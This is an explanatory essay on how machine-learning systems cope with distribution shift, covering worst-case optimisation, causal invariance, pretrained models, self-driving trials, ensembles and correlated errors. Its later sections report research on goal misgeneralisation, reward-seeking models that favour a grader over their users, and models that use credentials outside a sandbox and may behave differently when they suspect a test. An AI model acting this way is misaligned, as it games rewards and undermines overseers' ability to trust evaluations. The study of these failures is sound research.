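Suppose one clinic in ten already uses the new booking system. A random sample of 29 clinics then has a 95% chance of including at least one. If one is included, the record's worst error is 50% and the test's is 20%, so the worst-case rule selects the test. Someone who pooled all the patients would probably keep the record, whose average error across the clinics is only 14%. If just one clinic in 100 uses the new system, the builders need 299 clinics for the same chance.

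Training on more patients from each clinic does not make up for having too few clinics, or too few training environments in general. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove that, in the worst case, the number of environments needed to get within ε of the best possible error grows at least as fast as some power of 1/ε, even with plenty of data from each. On DomainBed, a collection of image-classification tests, they found that accuracy in new environments kept rising as the number of training environments increased. A few dozen can be enough when environments vary in a regular way. In one artificial task in *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025), the error fell below 10% with 20 training environments and below 5% with more than 50.

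All of this applies to new draws from an unchanged pool. If nobody has invented the new booking system yet, even a sample of 10,000 clinics would not reveal the problem. A change in the pool can also make a rare failure common. If 1% of clinics use the system when the builders take their sample, a rule that fails only in those clinics meets a very strict standard, but it will fail everywhere if every clinic later buys the system.

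Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, treat the change from one period to the next as random too. They consider worst-case sets too pessimistic for many social and economic problems, where many small causes add up and nobody is trying to make the predictions fail. In their model, the shocks to the relationship between inputs and outcomes average zero and don't tend to continue in the same direction. To estimate a method's error, they multiply the strength of each shift by the method's sensitivity to it and add up the results, which gives a rough total.

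They used the model to compare ways of predicting long-term outcomes, for which the latest complete records are always old. The best method used older records to estimate how early results relate to later ones, then applied that relationship to the early results of a more recent group. It substantially reduced prediction errors in data on asylum seekers in the Netherlands and on early childhood education in the United States. The model suits an economy that drifts in many small ways, rather than one large change in a single direction, such as a new booking system.

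### Mechanisms that survive a change in their inputs

The pool contains only changes that have already happened somewhere. Reasoning about causes can cover changes that have happened nowhere, because a mechanism often keeps working in the same way when its inputs change. A drug that lowers blood pressure does so whether doctors prescribe it rarely or often. If C stands for all the direct causes of an outcome Y, one can write

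Y = f(C, noise).

An intervention that changes C, or anything else except the mechanism f and its noise, does not change this equation. So if no hidden cause affects both C and Y, the distribution P(Y|C) stays the same, though the correlation between Y and other variables may change.

Zuo and Wang (2026) describe the resulting guarantee in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*: if the noise is added to the effect of the causes, predicting from C minimises the worst-case loss over all shifts that preserve the mechanism for Y. This is the same minimisation as in DRO, except that the set of shifts is defined by interventions instead of distance. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) points out that such a set can include shifts of any strength and need not be centred on the training data.

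People often don't know the causes of an outcome Y. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction, which looks for them using records from several environments. A group of inputs V is invariant if P(Y|V) is the same in every environment. The method checks every possible group and keeps only the inputs that belong to every invariant group.

Suppose the builders again have records from a second clinic that already uses the new booking system. Among frequent visitors, 90% are ill at the first clinic and 50% at the second, so the visit record is not invariant. Among patients with a positive lab test, 80% are ill at each clinic, so the lab test is invariant. The empty group, which contains no inputs, is also invariant, because half of all patients are ill at each clinic. Invariant causal prediction uses only inputs that belong to every invariant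 group. No input does, so the method uses neither the record nor the test, and its predictions are no better than a coin toss. It leaves out the lab test, which seems a natural input to use, because it is designed to find causes of illness and a lab result is an effect.

The lab test's invariance is also fragile because the test result is an effect of the illness. If only 10% of the second clinic's patients were ill, 31% of those with a positive test would be ill instead of 80%, and the test would fail the check even though it worked just as well.

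Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for stable predictions without naming causes. It can therefore use images, in which no single pixel is a meaningful cause. A network learns to turn the inputs into features for which one classifier is the best choice in every training environment. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the usual formula, which adds a penalty to the ordinary error:

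sum over environments of [error + λ × (slope of the error as one scales the model's output)²].

If making the output slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the model is not the best one there, and the method penalises it. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

In the two-clinic example, let illness, the lab test result and the visit record each take the value +1 or −1, with squared error as the loss. The best prediction from the visit record alone multiplies it by 0.8 at the first clinic and by 0 at the second. For the lab test, the best multiplier is 0.6 at both. Apart from always predicting 0, the only weighted sum of the two inputs that avoids a penalty at both clinics is 0.6 times the lab test. IRM with a large λ would therefore use the lab test, which is what the builders would want in world A but not in world B.

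Causal knowledge can sometimes carry over even when a hidden cause has changed. In the earlier example of a drug that goes mainly to severe patients, suppose that treated patients at one hospital recover 40% of the time if their illness is severe and 80% of the time if it is mild. At another hospital, only a quarter of treated patients are severe. Someone who knows this can calculate the second hospital's recovery rate without seeing any recoveries there:

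0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 80% = 70%.

This works only if severe cases recover at the same rate at both hospitals, mild cases do too, and somebody recorded severity.

### When the hidden cause shifts

If nobody has recorded the hidden cause, these methods may have nothing stable to find. In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues where a regression learned the wrong slope, IRM and group DRO did too. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) concludes that, with hidden confounding, finding an invariant set of features is necessary but not sufficient.

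*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. An imitator learns to choose a route by copying an expert. The exposed route always succeeds in calm weather and never in wind, while the sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. During the expert's demonstrations, the wind blows 25% of the time, so both routes succeed 75% of the time. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time.

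The imitator can't see which way the expert is facing. It has a compass that shows this correctly in calm weather and reverses it in wind. In the demonstrations, the expert takes the route the compass indicates 3/5 of the time when that is the exposed route and 6/7 of the time when it is the sheltered one. Following the compass is therefore the best way to predict the expert's choice. After the demonstrations, the weather changes so that the wind blows 75% of the time.

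| Policy | Success with wind 25% of the time | Success with wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75% | 58% |
| Follow the compass | 69% | 40% |
| Ignore the compass and take the sheltered route as often as the expert does | 75% | 58% |
| Ignore the compass and always take the sheltered route | 75% | 75% |

When it is windy, the imitator that follows the compass takes the exposed route two-thirds of the time and fails each time. The wind is the hidden confounder because it affects both the compass and the chance of success.

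Worst-case training doesn't help if it only reweights the observations. For each compass reading, following the compass is the best guess about what the expert would do, so it is also the best guess on average, whatever the weights. Tagor and colleagues prove that a class of robust imitation methods therefore returns the policy that succeeds 40% of the time.

The policies that ignore the compass do better because their designer has a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which others. In it, the compass affects neither the expert's choice nor the result, so the designer can exclude it without data from the windier environment. A policy that ignores the compass and matches the expert's frequencies is then guaranteed to match the expert's success rate, however often the wind blows, but that rate itself falls to 58%. If a landslide closed the sheltered route, a policy that always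 took it would never succeed.

Larger simulations gave similar results. Tagor and colleagues trained an ant-like robot to cross mazes in a hidden wind that later changed. After the change, the expert succeeded 88% of the time in the medium-sized maze, the four methods that used the diagram succeeded between 74 and 91% of the time, and the four ordinary methods succeeded 0% of the time. The ordinary methods had done about as well as the ones that used the diagram before the wind changed, so testing in the old environment could not have revealed the problem.

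### When non-causal inputs help

Inputs that don't cause the outcome can still be worth keeping, despite what the compass example might suggest. At the clinic, discarding them would mean discarding both inputs. Evidence from real data also counts against always discarding them. Reddy and colleagues tested several methods on tabular prediction tasks such as hospital readmission and income, using three sets of inputs: a conservative list of causes, a longer list that added arguable causes, and everything available. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, in new environments.

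| Method | Causes only | Arguable causes added | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

Using only the clearest causes was the worst choice for every method. The evidence for using every input is weaker, because most of XGBoost's gain came from adding the arguable causes, and adding the remaining inputs slightly reduced the accuracy of the neural network and group DRO. The ranking of methods is also somewhat uncertain, because the results are averages over five random choices of settings, without careful tuning, which puts methods that depend heavily on their settings at a disadvantage.

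A non-causal input can help by standing in for an unrecorded cause, which is safe as long as the connection between them holds. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that a correlation due to a confounder can be very stable if both of the confounder's effects are natural, such as biological processes that work the same way in different populations. Zuo and Wang cite an argument that many benchmarks make ordinary training look better than it is because their shifts leave stable non-causal correlations intact.

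Zuo and Wang show how the best choice depends on the shift. In their example, an outcome Y has an observed cause C and a hidden cause H, and X is a proxy that reflects both:

Y = H + C + noise, X = H − C + noise.

The four sources of variation (H, C and the two noise terms) are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Before any shift, the best prediction from C alone is C, and the best from both inputs is (3C + X)/2. Using the same formulas after a shift gives the following average squared errors.

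| Inputs | No shift | Mean of H rises by 2 | Extra noise in X (standard deviation 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C and X | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Using only the observed cause, C, is much worse when the hidden cause, H, shifts, because X carries some information about that shift, but it is better when X becomes unreliable. An invariance check over environments in which the mean of H varies would reject every set of inputs, including C alone, even though the equation for Y never changes.

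Zuo and Wang therefore propose learning when to use a proxy. Their method fits one predictor for each group of inputs on data from all the training environments. It then uses summaries of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations, to learn which predictor does best in which environments. In a new environment, it needs only a batch of unlabelled cases to compute the same summaries and choose a predictor. In the example, extra noise in X increases its variance, and the method learns to drop X when that variance is high.

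They tested the method on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each of 730 days as an environment and using four weather measurements as inputs. Its mean squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four inputs. No input met the standard for invariant causal prediction, which had an error of 47.4. A more flexible method that adjusted every coefficient to the day's weather had the lowest error, 30.4.

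Such flexibility is risky in an unfamiliar environment. Zuo and Wang predicted incomes across the United States with a flexible model that used fixed summaries of each state's data. Its squared error was 24.1 in Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. Ordinary regression had an error of 0.78 there, and the restricted method, which chooses among inputs, had 0.89. With learned summaries, the flexible and restricted methods were almost equal across the country, and both were only slightly better than ordinary regression.

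The method also can't always distinguish extra variation in H from extra noise in X, because the two can have exactly the same effect on the distribution of C and X. X becomes more useful in the first case and less useful in the second, so no rule that uses only unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both. The clinic has the same problem in worlds A and B.

### Choosing the set is a forecast

Each of these guarantees holds as long as the future falls within its set. If the lab test keeps working, following it will be right for 80% of patients whatever happens to the visit record, so nobody has to predict that. A set is also easier to get right than a single forecast because it only has to include the future that occurs, but the builders still have to predict that it will.

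Some methods make this forecast explicitly. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a radius that the next period's forecast error will stay below a chosen share of the time. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses held-out data to set the radius, enlarging it until the actual cost stays within the method's worst-case bound often enough. Both methods use the size of past errors to determine how much change the set allows. At the clinic, the record's accuracy had fallen by two points a year. A radius based on those changes would put its lowest accuracy next year at about 88%, and the worst-case rule would still follow the record.

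Another common choice is a radius that makes the set contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. Gotoh and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect this probability to be related to good performance on new data. When the 95% is calculated from the size of the past sample, it also covers only the error in estimating the old environment.

The other ways of choosing a set of futures also depend on forecasts. Sampling clinics assumes that next year's clinics will come from this year's pool, and using a causal diagram assumes that the mechanisms in it will keep working. These are linking assumptions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out that methods differ in what they assume will stay the same.

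Enlarging the set makes the forecast safer, but eventually the set stops being useful. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* includes an artificial purchasing problem in which a buyer must order an amount between 0 and 1 before knowing how much they will need. Each unit ordered costs 1, and each unit short costs a further 20. If the buyer knew the distribution of needs, the best order would be enough 95% of the time. At a radius of 1, the set contains every distribution of needs between 0 and 1, and the worst-case decision is to order the maximum. The buyer never runs short, but would have placed the same order without any data.

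## Whether broader training leaves fewer surprises

Considering more possible futures makes a worst-case rule more cautious, until the data no longer affect its choices. Training on more kinds of data doesn't have this drawback. Advocates of scale argue that a system trained on nearly everything ever recorded will meet few new kinds of things, and that it can reason about those it does meet.

The builders of the clinic's model never considered a change to the booking system, but other clinics have changed theirs, and administrators have probably written about the effect on visits. A model trained on that text and on records from thousands of clinics has data about a possibility the builders missed. If it is also given the clinic's own notices, it could infer that a schedule unrelated to health makes the visit record useless, even without an example of this exact change.

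For this to work, the system has to find the notice and also draw the right conclusion. Let h be the chance that it does both. It then switches to the lab test and is right for 80% of patients, and otherwise it keeps following the record and is right for 50%. If a share q of patients come after the change, its overall accuracy is

90% × (1 − q) + (50% + 30% × h) × q.

Always following the test scores 80%. If h is zero, the system beats this score only when q is below 25%. If h is one half, the limit rises to 40%, and if h is 1, the system is at least as good for any q. The two-worlds argument does not rule this out, because the notice is new data that distinguishes world A from world B, but someone must have written the notice.

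How fast broader training uses up the supply of new things depends on how common the rare ones are. Suppose that the k-th most common kind of event has a probability proportional to 1/k². After n training cases, the chance that the next case is of a kind not yet seen is about

0.69/√n.

This is 0.7% after 10,000 cases and 0.07% after a million, so a hundred times as much data makes surprises ten times rarer. At the lower rate, a system that handles a million cases a day would still meet about 690 cases a day of kinds absent from its training data, even if the source of events never changed.

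### What pretrained models bring to a new problem

Some of the clearest evidence for the scaling reply comes from the sine curve. A neural network trained from scratch failed to extend it, with an error of 155.9%. Aguilar and colleagues gave the same problem to two models that other researchers had trained on large datasets: TimesFM, which forecasts time series, and TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. They left both models' parameters unchanged. The table gives the models' errors outside the range of the data, again as a percentage of the average size of the true values.

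| Model | Extra inputs | Error if the truth is the sine | Error if the truth is the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | none | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | sin x and cos x | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| TabPFN | none | 226.2% | 101.0% |
| TabPFN | sin x and cos x | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Without any help, TimesFM continued the wave far better than the network trained from scratch. Its broad pretraining seems to have supplied the assumption that patterns repeat, which is true of many time series. When the data came from the polynomial instead, which does not repeat, TimesFM still predicted a wave, and its error was 99.8%.

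TabPFN needed someone to supply the repeating inputs. In a second problem, the true curve was x². The models had data between 1 and 2 and had to predict values up to 10. Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line but, unlike using sin x and cos x as inputs, leaves the new inputs outside the old range. A linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%, compared with 28.3% for TimesFM and 85.4% for TabPFN, so even with the right form, the pretrained models did much worse than a model that could extend a straight line.

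### Driving in unfamiliar cities

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (January 2025), Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues doubted that scale would make AI systems robust to unknown unknowns. Their example was a self-driving system trained only in the United States and then used in the United Kingdom without further training (zero-shot transfer). They thought this "exceedingly ambitious", although human drivers manage it regularly.

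Wayve, a London company, trains a network to turn sensor readings directly into driving decisions. IT之家's *伦敦自动驾驶公司Wayve成海外资本新宠儿* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, explains that the system doesn't need a map of an area in advance or code for local conditions. Wayve's engineers argue that rules written in advance can't cover every rare situation, because nobody can foresee them all. By July 2026 the company had completed zero-shot tests in 500 cities around the world, according to TechNews' *Wayve 加速北美市場布局，卡位美國聯網車新政製造的機會窗口* (2026).

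In September 2026 Wayve and Uber opened London's first self-driving taxi service. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver at the wheel, hands ready to intervene, and Wayve (2026) describes the rides as supervised. Waymo, Google's sister company, carries passengers in the United States with nobody at the wheel. Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (2026) reported that the company had opened in four new American cities within a month. Waymo had also planned to start commercial service in London that September, but by mid-month it had no permit. Its preparations abroad are more cautious than a zero-shot test. Before launching in Germany, it will map the streets and send out cars with specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

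A system that can drive in hundreds of cities without local training makes the example from Lehman and colleagues look much less ambitious than it did in 2025. It also weakens one of their arguments, that robustness is unlikely to emerge from methods whose mathematics assumes a fixed environment, because a trained system can cope with new cities even if the mathematics leaves them out. But this is not quite the test they described. Wayve comes from London, so its taxi service there does not show transfer from the United States, and Waymo had yet to open in London.

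The number of cities is better evidence about places than about rare events. If the 500 cities were a random sample and a local difficulty appeared in none of them, one could be 95% confident that it exists in fewer than 0.6% of cities. But if an unforeseen event happens once every ten million miles, wherever people drive, a million miles of testing would have a 90% chance of missing it. Each year, a fleet that drives 50 million miles would encounter it about five times. Supervised rides also don't show what the car would do if nobody were there to take over.

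### Who chooses the simulated events

Developers can try to make up for the lack of rare events by simulating them. A learned world model is a network trained on recordings to predict what will happen after each possible action. Engineers can use one to generate simulated drives in which a child runs into the road or a lorry loses its load, and train the driving system on them.

If engineers request the events, the simulator covers only those on their list. Lehman and colleagues call this general approach "anticipate-and-train", in which people collect many problems, add others they think might arise, and train one policy on all of them. They give the example of a lorry carrying traffic lights in its trailer, which has confused self-driving cars. A world model might produce a convincing video of this, but only if somebody thinks to ask for it.

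Sampling events at random from the world model needs no list, but common events will also be common in the simulation. A million artificial patients generated from the clinic's old records would have visit records that are right 90% of the time, so the builders would choose the same rule as before. An automated search for cases where the system fails is more promising because it can find combinations of events that no engineer had thought of, though only those the world model can generate.

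The builders could also spoil each input in turn, without asking what might cause it to fail. Suppose they replace the visit record with random values for a share m of the simulated patients and the lab test for a share n. The two rules then have these accuracies:

visit record: 0.9 − 0.4m

lab test: 0.8 − 0.3n

Training selects the test if the builders spoil only the record and m is above 25%, but it still selects the record if they spoil both inputs equally often. The shares play the same role as the probabilities of worlds A and B, and the builders have to choose the shares without knowing which change is coming.

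A simulator can also model every part correctly but get the connections between them wrong. Lehman and colleagues cite the American mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders relied on models in which large numbers of risky loans could not default together. Suppose 20 borrowers each have a 10% chance of defaulting in a given year. If they default independently, the chance that at least half default is about 7 in a million. Now suppose that house prices crash one year in ten, and that each borrower's chance of default is 50% in a crash year and 5.6% in other years. Each borrower's average chance of default is still 10%, but the chance that at least half default in the same year is now almost 6%. A lender who optimised against the first model would make more of these loans because they looked safe, and would lose more in a crash.

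### How language models age

A language model's training data end at a known date, so researchers can check how well broad training holds up afterwards. To do this, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, built a benchmark called FreshBench. It uses newly published text and asks models to predict events, so the answers can't be in their training data. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined over time and that models had significant biases towards some periods.

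A model's accuracy can drop after its training data end even if the world has stopped changing. It might answer 95% of questions correctly about events just before that point and 65% about events just after, because it may have read the outcomes of the earlier events but has to forecast the later ones. A further fall, say from 65% to 58% over the next two years, is better evidence that the model is ageing. Even then, the later questions may simply be harder, and testing a newer model on them as well would show whether they are.

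Retrieval can repair part of the loss. The system searches recent text and adds what it finds to the model's input, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Suppose a model could answer 60% of questions about recent facts without help and 95% if it had a page that contained the answer. If the search finds such a page for 70% of the questions, accuracy rises to

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%.

The search then recovers 70% of the loss, or less if the questions it fails on are harder than average. Retrieval helps much less with forecasts, because nobody has yet written down the outcome. It is also better at supplying facts than their consequences. An announcement of the clinic's new booking system would probably discuss appointments and not diagnosis, so the model would still have to make that connection itself. Extrapolating a model's parameters, the other way to update it without new data, rarely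 beat the latest model in Madaan and colleagues' tests.

### Competence and aims

A system can remain capable in a new environment but use its abilities for something its developers never intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall the best-known demonstration, an experiment by Langosco and colleagues from the early 2020s. An agent in a video game earned a reward for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran to the end without collecting it.

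Training on more levels, even with more varied scenery and obstacles, would not have helped if the coin had stayed at the right-hand end, because running to the right and collecting the coin would still have earned the same reward. Levels with the coin elsewhere would have rewarded the two aims differently, but perhaps only slightly. If the coin had been elsewhere in 2% of the levels, an agent that only ran to the right would have lost at most 2% of the reward. To add such levels, the designers would also have had to suspect that the coin's position mattered.

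Variety may even favour some unintended aims. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments. One of these is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that, whatever the task.

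A calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a strategy succeeds with probability n/(n + 100) after n useful practice attempts. Training allows 10,000 attempts for a general strategy and 10,000 for tricks that each work in one environment. With a single environment, both succeed 99% of the time. With 100 environments, each trick gets only 100 attempts and succeeds 50% of the time. The general strategy still succeeds 99% of the time if everything it learns in one environment carries over to the rest. If nothing carries over, it succeeds only 50% of the time, the same as the tricks.

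*Physics of RL*, a blog post, examines the same question with a more detailed toy model. In the model, reward-seeking attempts become more common when they earn more reward than other attempts, and each way of working improves with use. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts out more successful or because it improves quickly enough to catch up. With more environments, it can win from a lower starting frequency. Each tenfold cut in that frequency multiplies the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win by about the same factor.

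The post warns against taking the details of its model seriously. The model treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing for the reward-seeking version of the skill. One reader objected that if reward-seeking merely adds a layer of reasoning on top of ordinary skills, training should not favour it, because the extra layer is a disadvantage. Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't determine whether training favours it or reward-seeking. Mistakes in grading can favour reward-seeking, because a model that seeks reward does better wherever the grader rewards the wrong answer, as when the engineer overlooks subtle bugs.

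The experimental evidence is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run without safety training. They used artificial documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one kind of answer and that its users or developers preferred another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. To check the method, the researchers also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, after training it to exploit flaws in its grading. Apollo Research reports an average shift towards the grader's preferences of 86% for this model, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. This shows that the method can detect deliberately trained reward-seeking, but the evidence that ordinary training can produce it comes from the o3 result.

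vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the result doesn't refute the earlier one, but reward-seeking is evidently not an automatic product of reinforcement learning. Neither experiment varied the number of environments while holding computation fixed, which is what a direct test of the prediction about variety would require.

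### Safety tests as a separate environment

Developers test a model's aims before release to predict how it will behave in use, but there is a distribution shift between the tests and real use. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. A language model may likewise recognise signs that it is being tested, such as an implausible company or a password left in plain view, and its behaviour may depend on them. Broad training probably makes these signs easier to recognise, because the training data include descriptions of how people test models.

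Suppose a developer deliberately weakens a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and tests a new model in it. The model uses files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3% of scenarios, compared with 30% for the developer's previous model. But its output also more often includes suspicions that it is being tested, so the lower rate may not carry over to real use.

The size of the problem depends on two unknown quantities. Let s be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios, and b its rate in the others. Then

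measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

If suspicion makes no difference, a and b are both 3%. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, b is 3%/(1 − s), which is 6% if it suspects a test in half the scenarios. For b to be as high as the previous model's 30%, the new model would have to suspect a test in 90% of the scenarios. So the new model has probably improved somewhat, unless it suspects tests very often.

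The rate in real use would be close to b if the model rarely suspected a test there and the situations were otherwise similar. The developer can count how often the model says it suspects a test, but the calculation must also include the cases where it suspects one without showing it. More realistic scenarios would reduce s and bring the measured rate closer to b, but only for the kinds of situation the testers thought to include.

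## What ensembles of models can and cannot reveal

Developers usually rely on one model, however broad its training. An ensemble is several models whose predictions people combine or compare. Developers can make the models differ by starting their training from different random parameters, giving them different samples of the data, using different architectures (network designs), or training them for different objectives.

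Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members, or taking a majority vote, cancels some of the errors that they don't share. Disagreement between members can also be a sign that an input is unfamiliar, because models that give the same answers on past cases may give different answers on new ones. Neither use works if the members all make the same mistakes.

### How much averaging helps

Suppose each of J models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have an average correlation of ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the standard formula for the average of their predictions:

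variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)/J × ρ).

If the errors are independent, averaging ten models reduces the variance to a tenth of a single model's. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.5, ten models reduce it only to 55%, and no number of models can reduce it below half. The effective number of independent models is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of models, so these ten are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

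Voting has a similar limit. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five models, this rises to 94.2%. Suppose instead that every model fails on the same 10% of cases, and fails independently on one in nine of the rest. Each model is still right 80% of the time, but the majority of three is right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more models cannot raise this above 90%.

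Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the general rule that if all the models in an ensemble are wrong together on a share β of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are wrong together on a quarter, as they would be by chance. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

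### The clinic's ensembles

Suppose the clinic's builders fit ten models to the same records, each from a different random start. The inputs have only four possible combinations, with plenty of data on each, so all ten models learn to follow the visit record. After the new booking system arrives, their predictions agree for every patient but are correct for only half of the patients. Averaging their probabilities doesn't help, because all ten give a patient with a negative test and frequent visits a 69% chance of being ill, when the true figure is now 20%.

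A pair of models made to differ is more useful. If one follows the visit record and the other follows the lab test, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Before the change, this happens for

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of patients.

Afterwards the models disagree on 50% of patients. Among 100 patients, the builders would expect 50 disagreements instead of 26, a difference of more than five standard deviations. They would soon know that something had changed, without waiting for any diagnoses. They could also detect the change from the inputs alone, by counting how often the test and the record conflict.

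The table compares the clinic's two worlds with two other changes. In one, the illness becomes rarer. In the other, a fifth of all patients have a new, harmless infection that makes them visit often and test positive, although they don't have the illness.

| Environment | Pair disagrees | Record right | Test right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 26% | 90% | 80% | 2% |
| World A (visit record fails) | 50% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
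| World B (lab test fails) | 50% | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Only 10% of patients are ill | 26% | 90% | 80% | 2% |
| New infection imitates the illness | 21% | 72% | 64% | 22% |

The two models disagree equally often in worlds A and B, so their disagreement can't show which input to trust. It does distinguish the new booking system from a rarer illness, even though either change would reduce the share of frequent visitors who are ill to 50%. The infection is the most dangerous case because it makes both models worse while increasing their agreement.

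When a question has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must agree. With more possible answers, an ensemble's failure is more likely to be visible in its outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) explains that when every member is wrong, disagreement among their answers reveals the failure, but identical answers hide it.

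### Programs written separately

Engineers relied on independent errors long before modern machine learning. In multi-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Two versions that disagree can't produce a majority, but their disagreement can still trigger a safe response. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

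*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. The researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently.

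The students had not copied one another. The shared faults that the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities, and some students had made the same mistake in geometry, such as forgetting one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson concluded that multi-version systems may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but they did not conclude that such systems are useless.

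Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Using several languages hardly helped. In each language, at least two programs failed together on 419 tests, and since there were only 429 joint failures overall, almost all of those tests must have been the same across languages.

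Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. That comparison makes voting look more effective than it was, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting was good at removing mistakes that only one program made, but much less effective when programs shared a mistake.

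### Neural networks on unfamiliar inputs

Deep ensembles apply the same idea to neural networks. The members usually have the same architecture and training data but start from different random parameters. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) states that a network should be very uncertain about inputs from a completely different dataset. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates this with a model trained on part of a sine curve. Its predictions go wrong outside the training range, but its stated uncertainty also rises.

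In an early large test, deep ensembles partly achieved this. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles of ten networks with several other methods on images, text and advertising records. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Ensembles did best on most measures, including calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Under medium or strong shift, single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from size alone.

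But every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. In a test with networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods made confident but wrong predictions on images from a dataset that contained no digits. These shifts also made the inputs look unusual, which can make the predictions of an ensemble's models disagree. After the clinic changes its booking system, patients' inputs still look normal, so this source of disagreement is missing.

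### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models can share errors even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models.

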